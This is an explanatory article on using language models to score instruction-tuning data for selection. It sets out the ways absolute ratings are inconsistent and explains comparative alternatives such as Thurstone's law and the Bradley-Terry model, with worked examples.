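# Rating instruction-tuning data with language models: inconsistent absolute scores and comparative alternatives

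## What does it mean for a language model to rate training samples?

Instruction tuning is a stage in making a chat assistant. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on samples, each of which pairs an instruction with a good response. For example, a sample might have the instruction "Turn this sentence into a question", the input "The shop opens at nine", and the response "When does the shop open?" Many samples have no separate input.

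During training the model predicts the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training procedure adjusts the model to lower this quantity:

loss = − Σ log P(token | all tokens before it)

*Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang et al., 2024), a survey of data selection, defines the sum over the response tokens only. The formula doesn't account for the quality of the response, so the model learns to imitate wrong answers just as it does right ones.

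Training samples are cheap to make. A Stanford group started with 175 human-written examples and had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, write about 52,000 more for less than $500 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). The group used the result to train a model, also called Alpaca. Raw pools have since grown much larger. *LoKiFormer* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns 6.5 billion raw items into about 2.5 million training samples.

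Developers select a subset of training samples to remove wrong or mismatched responses, keep common and easy tasks from crowding out rare ones, and save training time. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat performed better after training on samples picked by DeepSeek-V3 than on random ones. As the subset grew, performance rose, fell when lower-quality samples were included, then rose again once there was enough data. The paper interprets this to mean that quality matters most when data is scarce.

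### The selection problem

Suppose a developer has a pool of N samples and a data budget of m, the number of samples to select for training. The ideal is the subset T of size m for which

performance(model trained on T)

is highest. Nobody can find it by trial. A pool the size of Alpaca's has more than 10^2,000 different subsets of 1,000 samples, and testing each one means training a model. So developers give every sample x a quality score q(x) before training and maximise the sum of the scores instead:

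Σ q(x), over the samples x in T

That problem is trivial to solve: sort the pool by score and take the top m.

The substitution can go wrong in two ways. First, a sum treats samples as independent, so two near-copies of an excellent sample both get selected, although the second adds little. Qin and colleagues treat diversity separately from quality for this reason. Second, they define quality, q, as the intrinsic value of a sample: a clear instruction with a correct, coherent and relevant response. Experiments are needed to show whether training on such samples produces the best model.

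Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, call the notion of high-quality data murky and define quality by its effect on training. They sorted samples by each of four simple measures, cut each ranking into three bins with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each bin, for 48 runs in all. The best predictor of the trained model's loss on unseen samples was the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt, which casts a little doubt on more elaborate notions of quality. However, they ran each setting only once and didn't test ratings by a language model.

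### AlpaGasus, the first well-known case

A language model that supplies q(x) is a rater. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) made the idea popular. Its rater and the models it trained are now several generations old, but the method is still used.

Chen and colleagues showed ChatGPT one Alpaca sample at a time and asked it to score the accuracy of the response from 0 to 5. It had to write the score on the first line and explain it afterwards. Because a language model writes from left to right, the explanation could not influence the score. ChatGPT scored in half-point steps. A correct reply that the capital of France is Paris got 5.0. A list of non-alcoholic drinks with some repeats got 4.5. An instruction to design a company logo, with a placeholder instead of a response, got 2.0.

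AlpaGasus set a threshold of 4.5 after examining the histogram of scores. Of 52,002 samples, 9,229 met it, or just under 18%. The paper then trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on those samples, using Alpaca's training script. Training time for the smaller model fell from 80 minutes to 14.

In GPT-4's comparisons of outputs, the new models beat models trained on all 52,002 samples on all four sets of test instructions. They also beat models trained on 9,000 random samples, which is a more informative comparison because it holds the amount of data fixed. Three people judged the 13-billion-parameter models' responses to 160 prompts, and AlpaGasus won 63, tied 64 and lost 33.

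Filtering helped much less on benchmarks with fixed answers. On three of four, it raised scores by around a point or less. On the fourth, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, training on the full data gave higher scores, 40.9 to 38.8 for the smaller model and 47.9 to 46.1 for the larger. Filtering seems to have improved the way the models answered more than their knowledge.

When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 4.0, the selection grew from about 9,000 samples to 39,000. Because scores moved in half-point steps, some 30,000 samples, more than half the pool, must have scored exactly 4.0. The filter also removed 88% of samples that mentioned a programming language, compared with 82% of all samples, and the resulting model showed no advantage at coding. Alpaca's coding samples may have been worse, or the rater may have been harsher on code, and we can't tell which from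 the scores alone.

### Rating formats

AlpaGasus used absolute scores: the rater sees one sample alone and gives it a grade. There are other ways to put the request.

| Format | One-line prompt | What the rater returns |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | "Rate this sample from 1 to 10." | A score |
| Pairwise | "Which of these two samples is better, or are they equal?" | A preference, or two scores |
| Several at once | "Rank these five samples from best to worst." | A ranking, or a score for each |
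| Against a reference answer | "Here is a correct answer. Rate this response against it." | A score |

Most of what researchers know about these formats comes from a related task, grading chatbots' answers. An early paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), describes the trade-offs. Absolute grading may miss subtle differences, and its scores are likely to shift more than preferences do when the judging model changes. Pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Alpaca's pool has about 1.35 billion possible pairs, so any pairwise method for training data can use only a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons.

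Rating training samples also differs from grading chatbots, where the grader compares two answers to the same question. Two samples from a training pool usually have different instructions, so the rater may have to decide, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a good proof.

A reference answer helps most where the rater is prone to mistakes. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to maths questions, and it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 cases. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and put that solution into the prompt, the failures dropped to 3 of 20. For open-ended instructions, a suitable reference often doesn't exist. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) left one dataset out of its reference-based tests for this reason. A developer who had a trustworthy answer to every instruction would probably train on those answers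 instead. A reference answer responds to the same instruction as the sample being rated, whereas a reference sample is another sample from the pool, usually with its own instruction, that is used for comparison.

Scores are easy to convert into preferences, since the sample with the higher score is preferred. Converting preferences into scores takes more work, but it is necessary for selecting data, because sorting a pool requires one number per sample.

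### Ranking needs more than filtering

Today, absolute ratings are often used to filter out bad samples. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of legal reasoning models, had a language model score samples from 1 to 10 on several dimensions and dropped any sample with a score below 7. *DKL* (2026) used a 1-to-10 rating to clean a test set of questions and answers about two books, and kept only items rated 10. This removed about 71% of the items that people had identified as ill-formed and reduced the larger book's set from 2,269 items to 1,554.

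A language model can filter out plainly bad samples even if its scores are somewhat inconsistent. For example, it might score poems half a point lower than recipes of equal quality on a 5-point scale. Suppose bad samples of both kinds score 2 or less, good ones score 3.5 or more, and the developer removes everything below 2.5. The half-point difference doesn't affect which samples are removed, because it is smaller than the gap between bad and good samples.

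If the same developer keeps only the top fifth of the samples and the cutoff falls at 4.5, the model gives every poem that deserves a 4.5 a 4. The developer then discards those poems but keeps recipes of the same quality. Top-m selection works only if scores, at least those near the cutoff, mean the same thing for every sample in the pool.

AlpaGasus was nominally a filter, but its threshold removed 82% of the pool, so it behaved like a ranking. In two of its published examples, ChatGPT gave 4.5 to a response about reducing plastic waste and 4.0 to one comparing commercial and investment banks. Both explanations cited too few specific examples. The half-point difference may well have been deserved, since the second explanation also cited too little detail on regulation, but it meant that only the first sample was used for training, even though ChatGPT had never compared the two directly.

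### How developers evaluate the trained models

To test a selection method, researchers train a model on the selected data and evaluate its outputs. The evaluator is usually also a language model. Papers commonly report three kinds of numbers.

Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the average is the model's score. In the original paper, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca scored 4.54 and GPT-4 scored 8.99. These scores are absolute, but every model answers the same questions, so an evaluator that grades maths answers harshly does so for every model. Samples in a training pool contain different questions, so the same harshness would lower the scores of maths samples relative to the rest.

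AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. The trained model and a fixed baseline model both respond to each one, and the evaluator gives the probability that it prefers the trained model's response. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. In the current version, AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both baseline and evaluator, so small models have single-digit win rates. The metric is known to favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. Their corrected version, which estimates the win rate at equal lengths, narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Both benchmarks remain in use. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), for instance, gives plain and length-controlled win rates.

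Head-to-head tests compare two trained models directly. Evaluators have a position bias, a tendency to favour an item because of where it stands in the prompt, so Chen and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if AlpaGasus won twice, or won once and drew once. They summarised the results as

winning score = (wins − losses) / total + 1

so that 1 means parity and 2 a clean sweep. Their human study comes to 1.19 on this scale. Some later papers call the same quantity a "win rate", which invites confusion with AlpacaEval's percentages.

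In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases where neither declared a tie, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. In the same study, a model trained on about 3,000 selected conversations scored almost as high on MT-Bench as one trained on the full set (5.95 against 6.00), but much lower on MMLU (37.3 against 47.1). A small, well-chosen set can therefore teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly without teaching it much else.

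The benefit of selection also depends on which model is trained. *TACOS* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper that proposes scoring samples in pairs, re-tested AlpaGasus-style selection with only the 1,000 top-scoring Alpaca samples. LLaMA2-7B did slightly worse when trained on these samples than on the full set, with 3.63 against 3.74 on MT-Bench and 2.69% against 2.74% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a difference of less than one instruction out of 805. Mistral-7B did clearly better with the selected samples, with 6.06 against 5.35 on MT-Bench and 4.91% against 3.42% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

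## In what ways are absolute scores inconsistent?

People who call absolute scores inconsistent may mean that the same sample gets different scores on repeated runs, that scores cluster on a few values so many samples tie, that different raters use the scale differently, or that one rater is harsher on some kinds of sample than on others. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

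A simple formula separates them:

score = round(offset + quality + noise)

Quality is the score the sample deserves. The offset is how much harsher (negative) or more lenient (positive) the rater is towards all samples of that kind. Noise changes from run to run and averages to zero. Rounding moves the total to the nearest grade on the scale.

| Fault | Part of the formula | Does averaging repeated runs remove it? |
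|---|---|---|
| The same sample gets different scores | Noise | Yes |
| Scores heap and tie | Rounding | Sometimes |
| Raters use the scale differently | Offset and rounding, which vary between raters | No |
| The rater is harsher on some kinds of sample | Offset, which varies between kinds | No |

Whether averaging repeated ratings helps depends on the noise. If a sample deserves 7.4 and the rater gives it 7 on some runs and 8 on others, the average may land near 7.4, but if the rater gives it 7 every time, the average is 7.

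Researchers who study exams use similar formulas. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of summaries:

log [P(grade c+1) / P(grade c)] = quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold(c)

The left side is the log odds that the rater gives the grade above c rather than c itself. Severity acts like a negative offset, the thresholds take the place of rounding, and the probabilities account for the noise. This model gives each rater a single severity for all summaries, but a training pool that mixes proofs with poems needs a separate severity for each kind of sample.

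### An example with maths and poems

Suppose a pool contains two maths samples and two poems. The rater takes 3 points from every maths sample and adds 1 to every poem. There is no noise, and all the numbers are whole, so rounding has no effect.

| Sample | True quality | Offset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths A | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Maths B | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Poem A | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| Poem B | 5 | +1 | 6 |

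If the developer can keep only two samples, they should keep Maths A and Poem A. Selecting by score would instead keep two poems, including Poem B, the worst sample in the pool.

The rater still orders the two maths samples correctly, and also the two poems. It makes mistakes only when comparing a poem with a maths sample. The offsets differ by 4 points, so a poem outranks a maths sample unless the poem is at least 4 points worse. If both kinds had the same offset, the ranking would be correct, although the offset would still change how many samples pass a fixed threshold.

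With noise added, the rater might score Maths A three times and give it 4, 6 and 5. The average is 5, the same as the score without noise and still 3 points too low. If the noise in one run has variance σ², the noise in the average of n independent runs has variance σ²/n. The offset is the same in every run, so averaging does not reduce it, and extra runs only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

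### Repeated runs give different scores

A language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same rating prompt can therefore produce a score of 4 on one run and 5 on the next.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently models score the same response. It used 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a preference-training dataset that gives a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. Twelve models scored each response on its own ten times, at a temperature of 0.7. The study then calculated the share of the ten scores that matched the most common one. This share was 70–80% for the most consistent models, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, and 40–50% for the least consistent. The measure counts a one-point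 difference as a complete mismatch, but most of the scores fell in a narrow range where one point makes a big difference to the ranking.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three open-weight models the easier task of deciding, yes or no, whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. They ran each model three times and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.33, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 0.63 and Qwen3-32B 0.79, all below the conventional standard of 0.8. Comparative judgments were noisy too. When choosing between two chatbots' answers, Qwen3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

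To make scores consistent, one can turn off random sampling so that the model always gives its most likely answer, but any error is then repeated on every run. In the summary task, this slightly lowered accuracy against human labels, while voting across the three runs, which can remove some errors, raised it. Qwen3 averaged 79.4% on single runs, 79.2% without sampling and 80.6% with voting. The other two models followed the same pattern.

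Even at a temperature of 0, trivial changes to the prompt can affect a model's ratings. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven models at this setting and altered the rating prompt slightly by adding a few typos, adding some line breaks, or replacing five words with synonyms. They estimated the underlying quality of each item and calculated how much quality varied among items with the same score. They called a rater consistent if that figure changed by less than about 10% between prompts. No model passed on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, the change between prompts was 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-4o mini. More detailed instructions generally reduced the change.

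A few changed scores can change which outputs rank highest, even when most scores stay the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model scored eight successive outputs for each of 39 tables in three separate rounds. All three scores were identical for 68.6% of the 312 outputs, and the typical gap was zero, although the largest was 25 points. However, the set of top-scoring outputs was the same in all three rounds for only 16 of the 39 tables.

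Averaging over many items hides this inconsistency. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the gap between the best and worst systems, but about as large as the gap between neighbouring systems in the ranking. Developers keep or discard each training sample based on its own score, so averaging across items doesn't help them.

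#### Some samples are noisier than others

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) used 1,000 prompt-response pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset that developers use mostly to train reward models (models that score responses during later training). Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano each rated every pair 30 times on each of four attributes, such as helpfulness. The variance of the repeated scores differed widely from pair to pair, so giving every pair the same number of runs wastes many of them on pairs that the rater always scores the same.

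Their method gives the next run to the item with the largest value of

variance of its scores / number of runs so far

If the variances were known, each item would get a share of the runs proportional to its variance. They aren't known in advance, so the practical version first rates every item about 20 times to estimate them.

Saha and colleagues simulated this by drawing from the recorded ratings. They tracked the error of the worst-estimated item, because a low average error can hide a few bad estimates. For helpfulness rated by GPT-4.1 nano, spreading 50,000 runs evenly gave a worst error of 0.41 points. The adaptive method reduced it to 0.27 with the same number of runs. Spreading 100,000 runs evenly gave 0.29.

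Halving the number of runs is useful, but 50,000 runs for 1,000 items is still 50 runs per item. At that rate, scoring Alpaca's 52,002 samples would take 2.6 million calls to the rater. The simulation also measured error against the average of the recorded ratings, so an offset shared by all 30 ratings would not count as error.

#### Steady scores can still be wrong

Not every study finds much noise. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small models score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score every time for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their scores were on average 23.0 and 9.5 points higher than those of nine human graders, and correlated only weakly with them (0.28 and 0.34). The human graders agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967, which is surprisingly high for a task that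 included judging writing, so the exact size of the gap may be less reliable than it looks.

Reusing stored answers can also make a rater look more consistent than it is. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent repeated requests through a service that stored earlier answers. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies of stored answers, so the noise appeared to be zero. Anand caught the problem because the copies had the same response identifiers.

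### Scores heap on a few values

In AlpaGasus, some 30,000 Alpaca samples scored exactly 4.0, which is direct evidence of heaping in an instruction-tuning set. The paper on DEITA, another data selection method, also notes that absolute scores bunch together. Heaping causes trouble when the data budget falls inside a heap. A developer who wanted 20,000 Alpaca samples could take everything above the heap, but would then have to pick almost 11,000 from within it, where the scores are all the same.

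In the experiment by Girrbach and colleagues, scores clustered near the top of the scale. Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10. The researchers attribute the high scores to the lack of a comparison, since most responses look strong in isolation.

Crowded scores produce ties. The study checked how often each rater scored the response GPT-4 preferred above the rejected one, and how often it scored the preferred response at least as high. The difference between the two figures is the share of ties.

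| Rater | Scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Rejected response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale helps only if the rater can make finer distinctions. A ten-point scale reduced ties for both raters. For Llama, correct orderings rose by 11.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 4.3, so the extra grades were informative. For InternLM, correct orderings rose by 17.4 points and wrong ones by 17.8, about what random tie-breaking would have produced.

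Girrbach and colleagues address the inconsistency by deriving scores from the rater's internals, for example by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, or by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations. This gives repeatable scores with few ties, and it raised average accuracy on pairwise tests by up to 5 percentage points. However, a probability-weighted score is in effect the average of infinitely many runs, so any offset remains.

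### Raters use the scale differently

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) shows that models can use the same scale very differently. Several models scored candidate solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the range, while Qwen3-235B gave most solutions scores near 10. Qwen's scores would be much less useful for picking the best solutions, even if the model could tell which ones were better.

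The most thorough measurements come from essay grading. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a 219-point gap. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores any constant added to a rater's scores, so a developer who chose a rater by correlation alone would not notice this difference in leniency.

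Updates to a model can shift its scores too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did.

If a single rater scores the whole pool and the developer keeps the top m samples, the rater's general harshness doesn't change which samples are kept, because it lowers every score equally. Harshness does matter when the developer borrows a threshold from someone who used another rater. With a rater other than ChatGPT, AlpaGasus's cutoff could keep half the pool or almost none of it. Harshness also matters when several raters share the work. If a provider updates the model after half the pool has been scored, the two halves have different offsets, and the ranking goes wrong as it did with the maths samples and the poems.

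Sunkavalli also estimated where the variation in the essay scores came from:

| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 60.2% |
| General harshness of the rater | 16.7% |
| Raters disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Noise between runs | 7.8% |
| Raters being harsher on particular topics | 1.0% |

Averaging repeated runs can shrink only the 7.8%. The 14.3% comes from the rater misjudging individual essays. The formula has no term for this, because it persists from run to run, unlike noise, and is specific to single essays, unlike an offset for a kind of essay. This limits how much any correction for harshness can help. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each rater's average harshness and subtracted it, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160, which is still large.

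Anand found similar disagreement among five open-weight raters, which remained after adjusting for how each one used the scale. This remaining disagreement was 2.17 times as large between raters from different model families as between raters from the same family.

### Raters are harsher on some kinds of sample

An offset that varies with the kind of sample does the most systematic damage to top-m selection, because it can push a whole subject out of the training set. It is also the hardest fault to measure, since low scores, like those of the coding samples in AlpaGasus, could reflect either a harsh rater or poor samples. Telling the two apart requires an independent measure of quality that is comparable across kinds of sample.

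Sunkavalli had 11 language models grade 1,400 English school essays from four sets and compared the results with the scores of two trained graders. Qwen3-32B's scores were lower than the human scores by 1.1% of the score range on one set and 31.6% on another. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were lower on every set, by 24.5% to 42.3% of the range. The two human graders differed from each other by 1% or less on every set.

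These offsets are large, but each set had its own grading guide and scale, so the instructions may account for some of the difference. The Portuguese essays covered eight topics under one guide, and harshness towards particular topics explained only 1.0% of the variance in their scores. Changing the topic within a genre therefore seems to matter far less than changing the task. However, the 1.0% covers only differences between raters. If all 12 models marked down essays on one topic, those essays would appear to be worse in the analysis.

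Tiwari's study covered kinds of text that are more typical of a training pool. LLaMA-3-8B's scores differed from human scores by an average of 36 points for maths answers and 25 to 27 points for factual questions, instruction following, reasoning and writing. Qwen2.5-7B's average error was larger for writing (22 points) than for maths (17 points). So different raters may be inaccurate on different kinds of text. But these averages ignore whether each score was too high or too low, so they can't distinguish a consistent offset from misjudgments of individual responses. Each category also had only 60 responses, all from a very small model.

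The offset may depend on quality as well as kind. On two of Sunkavalli's four English sets, the raters became harsher relative to people as the essays got better, which narrowed the gap between the scores of good and bad essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Narrowing the gap doesn't change the order of samples within a kind, but after rounding it creates more ties among the strong samples that a developer most needs to tell apart.

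Only some of these inconsistencies have been measured on actual training data. Researchers have measured heaping on instruction-tuning samples, and both noise and heaping on the closely related data used for preference training. Several raters also scored the same instruction-tuning pool in the development of DS2, a method for correcting scores. Offsets between kinds of sample have been measured against human grades only on student essays and, less cleanly, on model outputs. Measuring these offsets on a training pool would require people to grade code, recipes and poems on one scale, and human graders might well have offsets of their own.

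## Why might comparing samples give a steadier standard?

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that no instrument can, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone assumed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time a person looks at it, and that in a comparison the specimen with the better impression wins. Specimens of nearly equal quality then swap places often, and very unequal ones hardly ever. The share of comparisons that one specimen wins therefore indicates how far apart the two are:

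S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impressions of each vary. The term x₁₂ is the first specimen's share of wins, converted to standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The term r is the correlation between the two impressions in the same comparison.

A judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual, which makes r, the correlation between the errors in the two judgments, positive. If the errors have the same standard deviation σ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r), so at r = 0.5 a comparison has half the noise variance it would have if the specimens were judged separately. But a very fine specimen can also make its neighbour look worse, which pushes r below zero. Thurstone thought this contrast effect was slight for complex specimens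 such as handwriting, and simplified the formula by setting r to zero.

### The judge's severity cancels

British exam boards adopted Thurstone's method to compare standards between exams, partly because examiners differ in severity. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, gives the algebra. If a judge has the same offset for essays A and B, then:

impression of A = quality of A + offset + noise in A

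impression of B = quality of B + offset + noise in B

difference = (quality of A − quality of B) + (noise in A − noise in B)

The offset disappears without anyone having to estimate it. The noise remains, so it still takes repeated comparisons to get a reliable result.

In *Let's stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004) wanted to replace marks altogether with comparisons, citing the psychologist Donald Laming's claim that "All judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". On this view, an examiner who marks an essay by itself is comparing it with remembered or imagined essays, which differ from one examiner to the next, so it would be better to show the examiner two real essays and ask which is better. Something similar may happen when a language model grades a sample by itself, but that is a guess.

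The best evidence against Pollitt's explanation is Benton and Gallacher's 2018 study, *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* It used 150 English essays that 17 examiners had each marked in the ordinary way. A separate group of examiners had compared the essays in random pairs, with about 13 comparisons per essay. Scores from comparisons correlated more strongly with the students' results in two other English assessments (0.57 and 0.61) than single marks did (0.48 and 0.54).

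Benton and Gallacher then rebuilt the same pairs from the ordinary marks, counting an essay as the winner if the examiner had given it the higher mark. The rebuilt pairs did about as well as the real ones (0.56 and 0.65), although no examiner had compared the essays side by side. They concluded that the benefit came from collecting many judgments and from the statistics that combined them, which removed differences in severity between examiners. The comparisons took over 20 minutes of examiners' time per essay, while marking each essay twice took about 14 minutes and predicted the other results about as well.

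This was one study of one writing task, but it raises the question of whether comparing samples helps when a single language model rates the training data. With only one rater, there are no differences in severity between raters to remove.

### What cancels in a training pool

A single rater's offset can still vary between kinds of sample. In the earlier example, the rater took 3 points from every maths sample and added 1 to every poem. If it compares samples using the same impressions, the results are as follows.

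| Samples compared | True difference | Difference in the rater's impressions | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths A and Maths B | 8 − 6 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Maths A (correct) |
| Poem A and Poem B | 7 − 5 = 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 | Poem A (correct) |
| Maths A and Poem B | 8 − 5 = 3 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Poem B (wrong) |

The offset cancels when the rater compares samples of the same kind, so the rater orders them correctly. When the samples are of different kinds, a difference of 4 points remains, and the rater ranks the worst sample in the pool above the best one.

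In the example, the offset never changes, so absolute scores also gave the right order within each kind, and cancelling the offset gains the developer nothing. Cancelling helps when the rater's strictness changes from one call to the next. Suppose the rater takes 4 points from Maths A in one call and 1 point from Maths B in another. Their scores are then 4 and 5, which puts them in the wrong order. If the rater sees both in the same call and is equally strict with both, Maths A ranks higher. Averaging several absolute scores would also reduce this problem, so the advantage of comparing depends on how much strictness varies between calls.

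Comparing can also separate samples that rounding has tied. Two samples that deserve 7.4 and 6.6 both score 7 when rated separately, but a side-by-side comparison may show that one is better. This could help in a pool like Alpaca's, where scores cluster on a few values. It works only if the rater can distinguish the samples and the prompt asks for a preference or a fine-grained score.

### Turning preferences into scores

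The usual way to turn comparisons into one score per sample is the Bradley-Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had described it in 1929. The model gives each sample a score s, and the probability that sample i beats sample j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The model uses the logistic function to turn the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Bramley explains that the model is almost the same as the simplest version of Thurstone's law, but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

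Simply counting wins would be unfair to samples that faced strong opponents. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give this as the reason why win rates aren't enough when only some pairs have met. The Bradley-Terry model takes the opponents into account by fitting all the scores together. It uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed results most probable:

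log-likelihood = Σ log P(winner beats loser), over all comparisons

Adding 10 to every score does not change the probabilities, so the data can determine only the differences between scores. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes the usual remedies, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to fix one score at zero.

#### An example with three samples

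Suppose A beats B twice and loses to B once, and B beats C twice and loses to C once. A and C never meet. The probability of this sequence of results is

P(A beats B)² × P(B beats A) × P(B beats C)² × P(C beats B)

If all three scores are equal, every term is one half and the product is 1.6%. The product is largest, at 2.2%, when A has a two-thirds chance of beating B and B has a two-thirds chance of beating C. A two-thirds chance is odds of 2 to 1, and the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each of these gaps is 0.69. The fitted scores are therefore 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C. The gap between A and C is 1.39, so the model predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, even though the rater has never compared them.

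With thousands of samples, a computer finds the scores by repeated adjustment. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, writes the model in terms of a strength γ = e^s, so that P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ), and updates each strength with this rule:

new γᵢ = wins of i / Σ [comparisons between i and j / (γᵢ + γⱼ)], over all opponents j

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
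| Starting strengths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one update | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| After two updates | 1.56 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Final ratio | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With so few comparisons, one surprising result can erase the ranking, even if it is only noise. Suppose the rater finally compares A with C, and C wins. A has now won 2 of its 4 comparisons, B 3 of 6 and C 2 of 4, and the best-fitting scores are all equal.

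#### When the model has no answer

If C had lost all three comparisons with B, the model couldn't give C a finite score, because lowering C's score would always make the results a little more probable. Hunter gives the general condition for a unique solution, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Ford. However one splits the samples into two groups, at least one sample in each group must have beaten a sample in the other.

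Large pools will often break this condition. If each of 52,000 samples takes part in five comparisons against evenly matched opponents, one in 32, or 1,625 samples, would win all five by luck. A developer with a data budget of 1,000 would have to choose among undefeated samples that the model can't rank. Real pools would probably have more undefeated samples, since strong samples win more than half the time. According to Bramley, most software sets such items aside, fits the rest and then extrapolates. Aczel and colleagues instead assume a likely range of strengths in advance, which keeps the estimates finite.

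The condition also fails if the model compares maths samples only with other maths samples and poems only with other poems. It can then rank samples within each group but can't rank a maths sample against a poem.

### Draws

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every comparison has a winner, so if the rater is allowed to answer "equal", the developer has to decide how to handle those answers.

The simplest rule counts a draw as half a win for each side. If A beats B four times and loses twice, the gap between their scores is 0.69. Adding six draws gives A 7 wins and B 5, and the gap shrinks to 0.34. Draws pull scores together, and if every comparison is a draw, all the scores are the same and the developer has paid more for the same ties that absolute scores gave.

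Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, used the half-win rule to rank language-processing systems. When draws were very common, the systems were hard to tell apart and a stable ranking took many more comparisons. But when the systems classified the sentiment of reviews, the ranking stayed stable across different random samples of pairs, even though about two-thirds of the comparisons were draws.

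Other models treat a draw as a third outcome. In Davidson's model, from 1970, the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a draw are in the ratio

γᵢ : γⱼ : θ√(γᵢγⱼ)

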